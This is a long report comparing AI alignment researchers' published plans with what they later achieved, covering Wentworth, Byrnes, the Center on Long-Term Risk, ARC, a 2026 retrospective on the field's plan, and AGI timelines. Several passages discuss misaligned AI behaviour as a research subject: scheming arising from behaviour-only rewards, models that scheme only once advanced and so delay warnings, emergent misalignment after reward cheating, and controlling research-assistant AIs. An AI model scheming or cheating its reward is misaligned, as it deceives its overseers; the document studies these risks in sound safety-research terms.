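His main defence is that he chooses problems that many different plans would have to solve. Someone trying to invent a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would succeed, but any design would have required quick prototypes and good ways to measure electric fields. He thinks abstraction has the same role in alignment. When his preferred goal for an AI changed in 2022, his daily work stayed the same. He would expect this if he had chosen the problem well, but it would also be expected if he was going to study abstraction regardless.

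Wentworth would also continue even if time were short, because he expects partial progress on the theory to be worth more than anything else he could do. It would help people ask better questions and recognize bad answers, even if AI systems do much of the alignment research, since someone still has to judge their work. He would change strategy only once AGI was about 18 to 24 months away, roughly the time he would allow for building the best system he could from what he understood by then.

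Several readers have questioned whether natural abstractions would be much use even if they exist. One suggested in 2022 that an AI might learn the concept of a tree well while safety depended on unusual cases, such as whether a palm counts as a tree. Wentworth answered that a concept is a cluster of similar things, not a definition with a sharp boundary. The reader replied that clusters also have boundaries, that these shift with the training data, and that most of the danger is probably near them.

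Wentworth gives a better answer in his 2023 post. If the AI's version of a goal never differs from the true goal by more than ε, the AI can overrate its favourite option by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε, so its choice falls short of the best by at most 2ε. Errors are therefore harmless if they are small everywhere. Wentworth agrees that an approximation that fails in some situations is dangerous, because optimization tends to lead to those situations. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can find concepts that remain accurate in every situation. His example of success is mutual information, a measure of how much one signal reveals about another. If a device's radio leak has zero mutual information with its secrets, no eavesdropper can learn them from the leak by any method. Nobody has yet found a definition of what people want that is nearly as reliable.

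In the comments on the 2025 post, one critic argued that concepts such as love and humour may come naturally only to minds built like ours. The bath example does little to answer this, because temperature is a fact about the water. Since 2022 Wentworth has said that experiments should settle which goals are natural for an AI. This is reasonable, but the experiments depend on interpretability methods that he doesn't have yet. The same critic thought natural latents lumped together very different things, such as one particular tree and the category "tree", and saw little sign that the two researchers were within a factor of three or four of being on track.

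Another commenter thought that retargeting the search made no sense, because a mind's values are spread throughout it. The commenter gave the example of someone stranded on an island whose mind is edited so that they spend 50 years on one problem in number theory. They would eventually ask why they were doing it, and removing their ability to ask would probably ruin their mathematics. A third commenter replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't hold, which suggests that planning and goals are at least partly separate. The critic accepted this for perhaps ten minutes of work but not for decades, and after a few hours' thought became somewhat more hopeful about well-defined research problems. The exchange concerns only the last step of the plan, and Wentworth's work on abstraction could be valuable even if the critic is right.

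The posts show that Wentworth responds to evidence, but mostly by changing his odds. In 2022 he was encouraged that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had all arrived at roughly the same problem. (When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant, he said that Garrabrant had not published much on it and that the two of them had not caught up for a while.) If that convergence suggested that abstraction was the right problem, then the field's failure to follow over the next two years should have raised some doubt. Wentworth concluded in 2024 that the field was making a mistake by focusing on language models instead of image networks. He may be right, since researchers also follow funding and fashion, but he gave the earlier agreement more weight than the later disagreement.

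The image editor had a similar weakness as a test. Wentworth and Lorell expected such a crude attempt to fail, so they learned almost nothing about the theory when it did, and only a success would have been informative. The 18-to-24-month rule doesn't help either, because it depends on how close AGI is, not on how the research is going. Wentworth has not named a research result that would persuade him to stop working on natural abstraction.

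## Plans for the coming year: Steven Byrnes's yearly reviews

Steven Byrnes plans only one year at a time. He mostly says what he will work on and seldom names a result, so his plans are much easier to fulfill than Wentworth's forecast of working algorithms by mid-2022. Byrnes has a doctorate in physics and began studying AGI safety in his free time in 2019. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit in California, has supported his research since August 2022.

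Byrnes published reviews in December of 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. He skipped 2023, so he has no public plan for 2024. All four reviews open with a line attributed to the evangelist D. L. Moody about fearing failure less than "succeeding at something that doesn't really matter".

### The research question

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually build an AGI that learns the way the human brain does, and he wants to know how to give it decent motives.

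He divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns about the world over a lifetime. The smaller part, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives that the genes specify. These make pain bad, for example, and eating good when a person is hungry.

The arrangement resembles reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns to act in ways that earn it more reward. Programmers write a reward function, the rule that decides how much reward each situation brings. Byrnes thinks the innate drives are the brain's reward function and that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes from them directly or indirectly. He points out that a learning program whose reward is always zero will act at random forever and never develop a concern for others. Researchers have also found small groups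 of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting.

Many evolutionary psychologists would reject this view because they think the cortex itself evolved specialized abilities. If they are right, the brain's reward function explains less about human motives than Byrnes believes.

Anyone who builds a brain-like AGI will have to choose a reward function for it. Byrnes expects developers to try obvious ones and fix whatever goes wrong, until the AGI is so capable that a mistake is catastrophic. He hopes that by then they can look up a better answer in the literature. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that draws on his work, agrees that the choice of reward function is a neglected question. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have explored the signals that drive learning much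 less.

Human social instincts are an obvious place to look for ideas, since they sometimes lead people to care about one another. But it is hard to explain what triggers them. If Jun tells you that Xiu finds you attractive, you will react differently than if he had named Fang. The cortex builds both thoughts from unlabeled learned patterns, and the innate part of the brain somehow has to respond to the right one.

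Byrnes offered a partial answer in November 2024, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It relies on brief moments in which one person's brain simulates what another person feels. He used this to explain a drive to feel liked or admired, and also compassion and spite, whose mechanisms he was surprised to find were related. Looking back a year later, he wrote that he finally had a way into the problem and was now filling in gaps. No experiment has yet confirmed the theory, and he had worried since 2022 that the necessary experiments might be impossible in humans.

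### Two plans, item by item

Byrnes's plans for 2023 and 2025 contain twelve items that a reader can compare with what came later. The verdicts below are about whether he did the planned work, regardless of whether the underlying problem was solved. He never reviewed 2023, so the evidence for that year comes from his later posts and a dated list of his work.

| Plan for | Planned work | What followed | Verdict |
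|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Move on from background neuroscience towards a theory of social instincts | A theory of laughter in August, and a first specific social drive to explain late in the year | Met |
| 2023 | Keep dividing time about 45/45/10 between the main project, other research and outreach | No account of his time | Cannot be scored |
| 2023 | Think more about environments for training an AGI | No post on the subject, and the same question in the next plan | Missed |
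| 2023 | Write a follow-up to a post on defending the world against dangerous AGI | Still undecided in December 2025 whether to change the original | Missed |
| 2023 | Do outreach to neuroscientists "from time to time" | No report, and no clear standard | Cannot be scored |
| 2025 | Work on what a brain-like AGI's reward function should look like | Several posts and a glossary | Met |
| 2025 | Work on training environments and test protocols | No line of work on either, and both return in the plan for 2026 | Missed |
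| 2025 | Clear a backlog of big-picture questions about AGI | Two major posts, and a third abandoned | Partly met |
| 2025 | Return to social instincts and to neuroscience in general | Three posts on human drives, but general neuroscience stayed on hold | Partly met |
| 2025 | Keep up with the rest of AGI safety | Long comparisons of his views with other researchers' | Met |
| 2025 | Continue teaching and outreach | Two podcasts, two conferences, a workshop and a revised talk | Met |
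| 2025 | "Probably" turn some posts into a peer-reviewed neuroscience paper in the spring | No journal paper reported, only PDF versions of blog posts | Missed |

Byrnes did four of the twelve things he had planned, did two in part and missed four. The other two can't be scored. He formally dropped none of them, although the big-picture post he abandoned during 2025 would have covered the defence question left over from 2022. He added at least three lines of work not planned for 2025: the economics of superintelligence, heritability, and what happens to an AGI's motives as it keeps learning.

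Byrnes's additions to his 2023 plan are hard to count because he had reserved nearly half his time for whatever else interested him. *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* lists 25 posts from that year, including pieces on schizophrenia, facial expressions and the hardware an AGI would need. The plan was broad enough to cover all of them.

Byrnes missed both items that named a particular piece of writing, while three of the four he met were general activities. He had hedged the journal paper with "probably", so missing it is a small failure.

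Byrnes also fell short of his plans to work on training environments. In 2022 he wondered whether an AGI raised in virtual reality would come to regard the virtual world as the real one. Raising it in a robot body might avoid that, but he couldn't see how a developer would make this practical or competitive. He returned to the subject in his plans for 2025 and 2026, and each post makes it look like a new task.

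Byrnes made his biggest advance in 2024, the year for which he published no plan. He spent most of that year following leads. Many were dead ends, but one grew into an eight-part series on how people understand their own minds. He could hardly have predicted this in December 2023, and closely following a task list written then might have slowed him down.

### From neuroscience to alignment in 2025

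In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes put the social-instincts project on hold. He wrote that he would most likely begin 2025 with the big picture of safe AGI and eventually return to neuroscience. In the 2025 edition, he recalled a firmer plan, to apply what he knew directly to the technical alignment problem. He described his aim for 2026, to solve that problem or make progress on it, as "the same as my plan for 2025". But in the 2024 post he had asked questions about reward functions without promising to answer them. The plan he recalled is more ambitious than the original and leaves out the return to general neuroscience, which never happened.

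Byrnes did move from neuroscience to alignment in 2025. He compared his research in 2024 to zipping down a street and his research in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He gave three reasons why neuroscience had been easier. Experimenters have already collected a lot of evidence about the brain, whereas nobody has a brain-like AGI to study. Questions about how the brain works are certain to have answers, but the alignment problem may not have a solution. And in neuroscience he was usually confused about only one small thing at a time and thought he understood the things around it.

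Byrnes was proudest of his work on reward functions. He had wanted to know how a program that learns from reward could become anything other than a ruthless optimizer. He argued that a reward function which judges only outward behaviour leads to scheming. By December he had a set of terms he considered indispensable for discussing the alternatives, but no reward function he would recommend to a developer. He also corrected one older post and added to another.

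In his work on social instincts, Byrnes described two drives in detail. One makes another person's welfare rewarding, and the other makes people's approval rewarding. He used the second to explain both norm-following and status-seeking. A colleague, Seth Herd, found a critical mistake in an early draft, and Byrnes had to rethink and rewrite all of it. He meant the work to help him predict what an AGI with similar drives would do, but at the end of the year he still didn't know.

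Byrnes made the least progress on continuous learning. He published two posts, remained "quite confused", and was unsure whether he still believed everything in the second.

The smaller projects were easier to finish. Byrnes spent a week on heritability and said the work had been surprisingly useful since. He also argued at length about the economics of superintelligence with the economist Matt Clancy and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, apparently without changing either one's mind.

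Byrnes did the main thing he had planned, but the problem remained unsolved. He described progress on each part of it. Through the year he also kept a list of things he had learned, partly to keep his spirits up. But he thought both of his broad ideas for a solution had severe problems, and he had no better ones.

### The two ideas and their problems

Byrnes had held both ideas since at least 2022. In the first, developers give the AGI a desire directly, such as to obey the law or invent a better solar cell. This resembles the last step of Wentworth's plan, in which researchers pick one of the AI's own concepts and make it the goal.

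However, a brain-like AGI would keep learning after that. Suppose developers give it exactly the desire to obey the law that they intended, and it later discovers possible actions that no legislator ever considered. It has to extend its idea of obedience to cover them, and it may do so in a way that would horrify the developers.

In the second idea, developers write a reward function inspired by human social instincts. Byrnes thinks this could work in principle because at least a few people grow up wise and kind. His biggest worry in 2025 was that these instincts might have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a society where no one has overwhelming power. An AGI might need those conditions for as long as it runs, and he doubted that developers could provide them.

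A reader had raised a similar worry in a comment on the 2022 review, asking what would restrain a being too powerful to punish if people behave well mainly because they fear punishment. Byrnes answered that he had no strong opinion about how a typical person would use such power, but that designers could probably leave out envy and the desire for status. His later theory allows a better reply, because a being that finds approval rewarding in itself would want it even from people who can't punish it. But that reply assumes the drive for approval would work in an AGI roughly as it does in a person, which he had come to doubt.

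The same reader pointed out that people feel much less for microbes than for one another, so an AGI might feel little for humans. Byrnes denied that compassion depends on similarity itself, since people love elephants. He suspected that simple cues matter more. For example, one face detector in the brainstem seems to respond mostly to three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. Programmers could give an AGI whatever cues they liked, but they would have to avoid making them too broad as well as too narrow, because an AGI that felt compassion for teddy bears would also be dangerous.

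The project might be worthwhile even if neither idea succeeds. A reader of the 2024 review doubted that Byrnes would ever find a description of human motives that programmers could put directly into an AI, but thought the research could still help mathematicians build a theory of agents broad enough to include people. The theory might need facts that only brain science can supply, such as roughly how much computing power a human mind uses.

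### The plan for 2026

Byrnes's main aim for 2026 was loose enough that any progress would satisfy it, but he also said a solution should include pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, explain which parts developers could test in advance, and fit into a sensible and ethical larger strategy. He planned next to work out what an AGI with human-like social instincts would do, and to return to continuous learning, if necessary by going back to the foundations of ethics.

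Early in the year he released a major revision of his introductory series, announced in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He had not listed this as a task, though it fits his general plan to continue outreach. When Byrnes finished the original series in 2022, at about the length of a 300-page book, he wrote in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* that it ended with seven open problems. The revised conclusion makes the design of reward functions a research priority alongside the study of social instincts. His 2025 work shows most clearly in this change, because newcomers to the subject will now see reward function design presented as one of the main things to work on.

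Byrnes also added a warning against relying on interpretability alone:

- Some of what an AGI learns may be nearly impossible to put into words, like the habits of a charismatic salesperson.
- Even if people can understand one of its concepts, it will have millions.
- It will keep changing, so an analysis can go out of date.
- A company that keeps pausing its AGI to check it may lose to one that doesn't.

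The changes over time also pose a problem for Wentworth's plan, because the concept researchers choose as a goal may later change in meaning.

The revision improves the explanation of the problem more than it advances a solution. Byrnes still asks what reward function and training environment would stop an AGI from being callously indifferent to people, and answers that no one knows. Around the same time, he argued that superintelligence is likely to be ruthless. The podcast host Liron Shapira discussed this argument with him in *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, and described Byrnes as thinking people should "still expect" this despite recent progress in AI. The argument gives a reason to look for a good reward function but doesn't supply one. Neither publication answers the two questions he had set himself for the year.

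On 4 December 2026 he published the next edition of *My AGI safety research*. It opens with a joke that likens reliably helpful ways of reducing AI risk to mythical animals. He says he has been working on the same threat since 2019, and copies most of his description of it from the year before.

### What a plan of work is good for

Byrnes can choose to spend a year on reward functions, but whether a good one exists is outside his control. MIRI forecast its spending better than its research for much the same reason. A researcher could therefore score "met" every year without getting closer to a solution, and a funder would learn only that the researcher had worked on the promised subject.

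MIRI's forecast of exciting results "reasonably soon" was also vague, but it could be proved wrong, and donors learned something when it was. Byrnes could get some of that benefit by adding one intermediate result to each plan. For example, he might promise pseudocode for a single reward function by December, along with the situations in which he expects it to go wrong. Readers could then learn something even from a bad proposal. He could also publish his list of things he learned during the year, so that others could say which of them they believed.

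The drawback of such a target is that it favours problems where results come easily. If Byrnes had promised at the end of 2024 to complete his theory of social instincts, he would have had a good reason to stay in neuroscience, where he was moving fast and enjoying himself. Instead, he moved to alignment because he thought it mattered more, and then had a slower and more frustrating year. His reviews record that choice and his reasons for it, which a list of completed tasks would not. They also show how he returned to social instincts in 2026 with the narrower question of what such instincts would do in an AGI.

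The record provides less evidence about his largest assumption. Byrnes guesses that large language models will stop improving before they reach AGI as he defines it, and that a brain-like approach will succeed instead. He made this guess in 2024 and repeated it in nearly the same words in 2025, conceding both times that the models were still improving. He also argues, independently of this guess, that someone should prepare for brain-like AGI because very few people are doing so. That is a good reason for the field to support some work of this kind. But how much the work matters still depends on how likely brain-like AGI is, and none of his yearly plans includes a test of that.

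Byrnes invites readers to challenge his plans, and he has reason to expect disagreement. He says nearly everyone working on safe AGI believes that many of the others are pursuing projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. He thinks this about many of his colleagues, and says they probably think it about him.

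## Plans and reviews from other researchers and small groups

Byrnes's plans depend mostly on how he spends his own time, but a small organization's plans also depend on who joins, leaves or falls ill. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London nonprofit, is the best example because it has also published candid reviews of most of the years its plans cover.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

CLR works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It expects that such a disaster would most likely involve advanced AI, so most of its research is on how to keep powerful AI systems out of catastrophic conflicts with one another. For example, two systems with different owners might bargain over a resource, and one might threaten to do something terrible unless the other gives way. Even very capable systems could misjudge each other, and the one that made the threat might then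 carry it out.

One remedy that interests CLR is a surrogate goal. Developers give an AI an extra goal of no real importance, such as keeping some useless object intact, and make it respond to threats against the object exactly as it would to threats against things its owners value. An opponent can then gain just as much by threatening the object. If it does and the bargaining breaks down, the owners lose only the object.

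Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the way parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the bargaining turns out. If o is the outcome they would otherwise have reached and f(o) is the outcome after the change, then

u_i(f(o)) ≥ u_i(o) for every party i and every possible o,

where u_i measures how much party i values an outcome. The parties can accept such a change without first agreeing on who would have won.

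In *Our plans for 2020* (2019), CLR said it would judge itself by "a set of deliberately vague performance questions", an approach inspired by GiveWell. One question was whether its work had produced research progress that helps reduce s-risks. Organizations are unlikely to answer that with an outright no. But CLR's plans also contain specific goals, eighteen of which are in the table.

| Plan for | Goal | What happened | Verdict |
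|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hold research workshops near London and San Francisco | COVID-19 ruled them out, and CLR thought online versions not worth the effort | Dropped |
| 2020 | Present its agenda at research organizations, on podcasts and at a conference | Talks at seven organizations, but the conference did not take place | Partly met |
| 2021 | Have the equivalent of 13.7 full-time staff | About 14 | Met |
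| 2021 | Study and publish on malevolence | Less progress than planned | Missed |
| 2021 | Get outside experts to assess its work | Not done | Missed |
| 2021 | Repeat the summer fellowship and start an introductory seminar | 14 summer fellows and two seminars | Met |
| 2021 | Publish a post on the governance side of AI conflict | Published | Met |
| 2022 | Review all its internal policies | Not done | Missed |
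| 2022 | Write up its understanding of AI conflict more rigorously | A series of posts, but most of the year's research on conflict stayed unshared | Partly met |
| 2022 | Run introductory and summer fellowships | Ran both | Met |
| 2023 | Scope out an agenda for testing how language models cooperate | Writing an empirical agenda became a priority for early 2024 | Missed |
| 2023 | Run the summer fellowship, if money allowed | Ten fellows | Met |
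| 2024 | Draft a manual for people who oversee advanced AI | Shorter versions of part of the material in 2025 | Partly met |
| 2024 | Write an empirical research agenda by the end of March | Still choosing a direction in February 2025 | Missed |
| 2024 | Run the summer fellowship | None, judging by CLR's later numbering | Missed |
| 2025 | Hire three researchers | CLR's review names one | Probably missed |
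| 2025 | Become known as a leader in one research area | Influential work on AI personas | Partly met |
| 2025 | Run the summer fellowship | Four fellows | Met |

CLR met six of these goals, partly met four, missed seven and dropped one. The table leaves out goals that were too vague to score and a few that CLR's later reviews do not mention, such as deciding in early 2024 whether to open an office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

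Four of the six goals CLR met were fellowship programmes. The first fellowship, in 2020, led directly to at least four hires and two grants, so CLR had good reason to keep running them. Its staffing forecast for 2021 was also accurate. Like MIRI's budgets, fellowships and staffing are largely under an organization's control once it has the money.

### Staff, money and self-evaluation

CLR blamed three of its seven unmet plans on illness or a shortage of staff. In *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, it made malevolence its second focus area, meaning the long-term danger from malicious people in power and the possibility that an AI system could come to want to create suffering. But a key researcher was ill for most of 2021.

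CLR also wanted a research lead and at least two full-time researchers for every priority area. By early 2022 it had three research leads, but only one had a group. Another lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, planned to spend 2022 on AI forecasting and on whether agents far apart in the universe would cooperate without communicating. He left for OpenAI that year before writing up many of his ideas.

Money was another constraint. In *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), CLR reported that it had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent and that staff had taken voluntary pay cuts. It made most of its plans for 2023 events conditional on raising more money.

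A group of about 14 people can lose a whole line of research when one of them falls ill or resigns. Nobody can predict which line it will be, but CLR's record suggests that a small group should expect this to happen often and promise less in its yearly plans.

The shortage of staff especially hampered CLR's attempts to evaluate itself. In *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR admitted that it had no systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers", and had lacked the capacity to fix this. It skipped the review of its internal policies in 2022 for the same reason.

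CLR repeatedly put off a third check. In 2019 it had worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy on guidelines for publicly discussing pessimistic views of the far future. It planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, postponed that to 2021, and then extended them to at least the end of 2022 while planning a more thorough reassessment. Its review of 2022 does not mention a reassessment.

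The verdicts in the table are based on CLR's own account, without outside evaluations, though its 2022 fundraising post includes some other people's opinions. Soares wrote that CLR occasionally made small amounts of progress he could recognize, and that it spent effort on what looked to him like obvious dead ends. He still thought the work deserved support because hardly anyone else was attempting it.

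CLR probably had its largest effect in 2021 by advising a new foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which committed $15 million to set up a Cooperative AI Foundation and gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for a related laboratory. In its plan for the year, CLR had mentioned advising the foundation but had not named either project. It had also planned to investigate whole fields before recommending grants, but it admitted that it had made no progress on this and had mostly looked at opportunities it heard about through people it already knew.

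### CLR's search for a research agenda

CLR's plan for 2021 relied on game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by interacting. By the end of 2022 it was moving towards tests of large language models, and for 2023 it prioritized scoping out an agenda for this work. A year later Jesse Clifton, by then CLR's executive director, planned to write an empirical research agenda by the end of March 2024 and hire people to work on it. But in February 2025, *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) listed three possible agendas, and CLR expected to choose by the end of March.

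Between the last two plans, which are about 14 months apart, the expected date moved by 12 months:

slip rate = 12 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.86

On this measure, CLR was barely closer to an agenda than before, but the two plans describe different tasks. Clifton wanted to measure spite and other traits that make conflict more likely. Taylor and Cook wanted a subject that would also build expertise and lead to collaboration with AI companies. CLR may therefore have considered an agenda in 2024 and rejected it. If so, it used the year better than the slip rate suggests.

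In 2025, CLR chose to study the personas that language models adopt, particularly emergent misalignment, and the choice worked well. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating on a task, also behaves maliciously in situations unrelated to the training.

CLR staff contributed to the original paper on this effect and led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. Trainers add an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, so the model learns to misbehave only when told to. Anthropic found that the method also prevents the misalignment that follows when a model learns to cheat its reward.

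Taylor and Cook wanted CLR to be known as a leader in one area by the end of the year. In its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR described wide interest in the personas work and follow-up research by OpenAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence of influence, but nobody surveyed CLR's reputation, and CLR shared credit for the original paper, so the goal is best judged partly met. Taylor had left before the review came out. CLR had announced in its *Summer Update 2025* (2025) that she would leave at the end of August, after six months as interim research director.

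The overseer's manual took longer than planned and ended up smaller. It was meant to advise the people in charge of advanced AI systems on how to stop those systems from locking in disastrous ways of bargaining. CLR was developing material for it in 2022, and in December 2023 Clifton expected to draft it within a few months. In 2025 CLR wrote up parts of its earlier internal work for colleagues who study acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another. It also published a post on how AIs might need to be "wiser" to avoid serious mistakes.

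CLR got closer to proposals that AI companies could use. At the end of 2021, it said its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or too uncertain to act on. Four years later, it had begun drafting policies on safe Pareto improvements for AI companies, and it planned to turn them into practical requests in 2026. CLR has not reported that any company has adopted any of these policies.

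Outsiders can check only part of this. CLR thinks drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, so it keeps much of its research private, as MIRI does. CLR acknowledged that this makes an informative public review hard to write.

### The Alignment Research Center's change of goal

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does mostly theoretical work. One of the central problems it studies is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check the answer. For example, a security system might know that a burglar has tampered with a camera while the guards watching the screen see nothing wrong.

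In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, a post from late 2022, ARC split its plan for ELK into three steps:

1. Define mathematically what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, allowing for arguments that are only probable.
2. Find explanations that are specific enough for the behaviours that matter.
3. Check whether a new instance of a behaviour has the same explanation.

In the camera example, ARC would first explain that the picture normally looks fine because the room is undisturbed. When the picture looks fine because of tampering, the third step should reveal that this explanation no longer applies.

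The post's author expected "significant progress over the next six months" on the first and third steps, but had no simple argument that the second was feasible and called it the main technical risk. This forecast is more useful than most in these records because readers learn where the plan is most likely to fail. But the author did not say how much progress would be significant.

*Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC's later account, reports that ARC was making faster conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 than at any time since the author first interned there in 2022. It attributes most of this to a more specific goal. This implies that progress was slower in the intervening years, but the forecast cannot be scored because the account does not show what ARC achieved in the six months the forecast covered.

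The new goal is to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling does. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and recording what happens. It works well for common behaviour and badly for rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a tester who tries 100,000 random inputs will see no catastrophe about 90 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

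ARC wants to estimate such probabilities from the network's internal structure instead. Its guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that some method of this kind can always do as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the larger plan, in which developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and keep training it until the estimate is acceptably small.

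This goal makes ARC's progress easier to judge, because people can run an estimator and a sampler on the same network and see which is more accurate, whereas they can disagree for years about whether something is a good explanation. A good result on a small network would not show whether the method works on a large one.

ARC had received similar advice. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked its ideas but wanted a less ambitious version that tested the assumptions behind them, rather than trying to lay the foundation of a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since it began working on such explanations. The 2025 goal is more concrete, as the commenter might have wanted, but the catastrophe estimator at the end of the plan is as ambitious as anything ARC proposed before.

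ARC also expects to stay with theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about solving them or grows large enough to branch out. This is an improvement on Wentworth, who has named no research result that would stop him, but ARC doesn't say what evidence would make it pessimistic enough. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director set another six-month horizon in which to push the research agenda and "see how far we can get". The same post predicts rapid growth within a few months, which anyone can check by counting the staff.

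### A plan for the field, recalled two years later

In April 2026 a researcher who had helped write an early post on company safety commitments asked on LessWrong whether the AI safety community had passed the point of no return. The first part of *Have we already lost?* (2026) sets out the plan for success as the writer had understood it in mid-2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise that they would pause if their models became too dangerous.
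2. Build AI systems good enough to help with research, and keep them under control with whatever methods worked.
3. Use their help to find technical and political solutions for much more powerful AI.

The plan was based on the belief that people could neither halt AI development soon nor solve alignment on their own. The control methods only had to work on systems that could make researchers two or three times as productive. The writer thought the third step had received the least effort because many people hoped to improvise it.

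The writer says the community largely did the work the plan called for. It worked on dangerous-capability tests, methods for aligning and controlling existing models, and interpretability, and it invested heavily in Anthropic. Byrnes also did the work he planned, and in both cases the problem remains.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* concluded that the first step had mostly failed. The original idea was that a company would stop scaling up its models when tests revealed dangerous capabilities. Most companies wrote looser policies than Anthropic's, many of which didn't mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic then loosened its own. AI had also progressed so fast that the writer could not rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, which left less time for everything else. The US government had become openly hostile to AI safety.

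The writer was also disappointed by the more ambitious research, none of which had "really paid off in a massive way". This included singular learning theory, which Wentworth considers a probable foundation for part of his plan, and ARC's work on explanations. ARC's report of its fastest progress in years is compatible with this, because theory can advance quickly long before AI developers can use it.

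The third part of *Have we already lost?* explains why the writer still answered no. Improvised alignment had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected. As of April 2026, the writer had seen no AI pursue a coherent goal of its own or deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work, and the written reasoning of at least OpenAI's models still seemed fairly honest. The US public remained suspicious of AI, and most government institutes and company teams working on safety still existed.

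Anthropic appears in both the good news and the bad. In 2024 many people doubted that it could keep up with OpenAI, but by 2026 its best models were competitive, so that part of the plan succeeded. However, Anthropic had also come to employ most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so if it is wrong about a central question, there are fewer people outside it to notice.

Commenters disputed several of these judgements. One thought the writer had described "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, rather than the whole field's plan, since others had deliberately worked on alternatives. The same commenter objected to treating the situation as lost once the community no longer controlled it, because governments and other actors might still steer it. Another said the writer exaggerated in claiming that the community has no independent existence outside Anthropic.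 Others found that claim plausible for technical work, since many worrying behaviours don't occur in small models and the large companies don't publish everything they find.

The sharpest objection was to the good news about well-behaved models. One commenter pointed out that this behaviour fits a scenario by Kokotajlo in which AI systems begin to scheme only once they are more advanced. If models had started scheming early, Anthropic could have published the evidence and made a stronger case for slowing down. Good behaviour in weaker systems is some evidence that current methods work, but if those methods don't work, it also delays the warning people would need.

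Commenters had similar doubts about governments and the public. The writer thought American hostility had made European countries more willing to oppose the United States, and mentioned their sending troops to Greenland. One commenter replied that 200 soldiers could not defend it. Another asked what a European leader could do to slow an American AI company, then suggested that the Netherlands could withhold the equipment used to make advanced chips. A third expected that the policies ordinary voters want would do little about the largest risks and could make better policies harder to pass.

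The retrospective is a weaker test of foresight than MIRI's published forecasts or Wentworth's posts, because the writer reconstructed the plan after learning how much of it had gone wrong. Hindsight can make a past plan look neater than it was, but it does not seem to have made this one look better, since the writer says some of the failures reflect poorly on "my naivete in 2024".

### The years without a review

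A comparison of plans with results can include only the cases where someone later reported the results, and people have less reason to report after a bad year. MIRI stopped registering forecasts after 2018, when none of its grades beat the forecast. Groups that close may have nobody left to write the review.

CLR continued its series, but its post of February 2025 gives plans for the year and no account of 2024. Staff had been leaving, and Clifton had stepped down as executive director in January. CLR evidently held no summer fellowship in 2024, although Clifton had hoped to raise enough money for a larger one. The only sign of this is the numbering of the fellowships, which goes from the fourth in 2023 to the fifth in 2025.

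CLR met six of the fifteen goals in the table, or 40 per cent, excluding the three goals for 2024. Including those three lowers the rate to six of eighteen, or 33 per cent. A drop is what we would expect, and it is small because only one year is affected.

The effect could be much larger across a whole field. Suppose ten groups each announce one goal. Six later report their results, and four of those six succeeded. The other four groups never report. The success rate among published results is 67 per cent, but the true rate is 40 per cent if all the silent groups failed and 80 per cent if they all succeeded. The lower end seems more likely, because successful groups usually want donors and recruits to hear about it.

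A missing plan or report does not always mean that the research failed. Byrnes published no plan for 2024 and then made his biggest advance. Some people also stop reporting because they have joined a larger effort. *Sequent* (Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, 2026) announced a new nonprofit that brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that pioneered the use of singular learning theory in alignment. Its researchers are betting on several lines of theory and experiment, "all of which could fail", and on AI systems to speed up the research.

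Sequent aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff by about June 2028, which will be easy to check. It will be much harder to judge whether it has met its research aim, which is to give people more confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, that things will go well. When researchers move to a new organization, their old plans may also go unreviewed because nobody there feels responsible for them, even if the earlier work went well.

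On balance, the missing reports probably make these researchers and groups look better at keeping to their plans than they are. The missing reports likely also make estimates of remaining time look more accurate than they are, since a group whose finish date keeps getting later is more likely to run out of money or patience before it publishes a second estimate.

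## Predicted dates for artificial general intelligence

The time a plan needs matters mainly in comparison with the time left before someone builds AGI. Several of the researchers in the earlier sections have said when they expect AGI, though often in passing and sometimes without a number.

### MIRI

In April 2017 MIRI wrote that its researchers had no consensus on the date. Their combined estimate put "medium-to-high" probability on nobody having developed AGI by, for example, 2035. But on average they also gave "moderately higher" probability to an earlier date than they had a year or two before. MIRI listed four reasons for the change:

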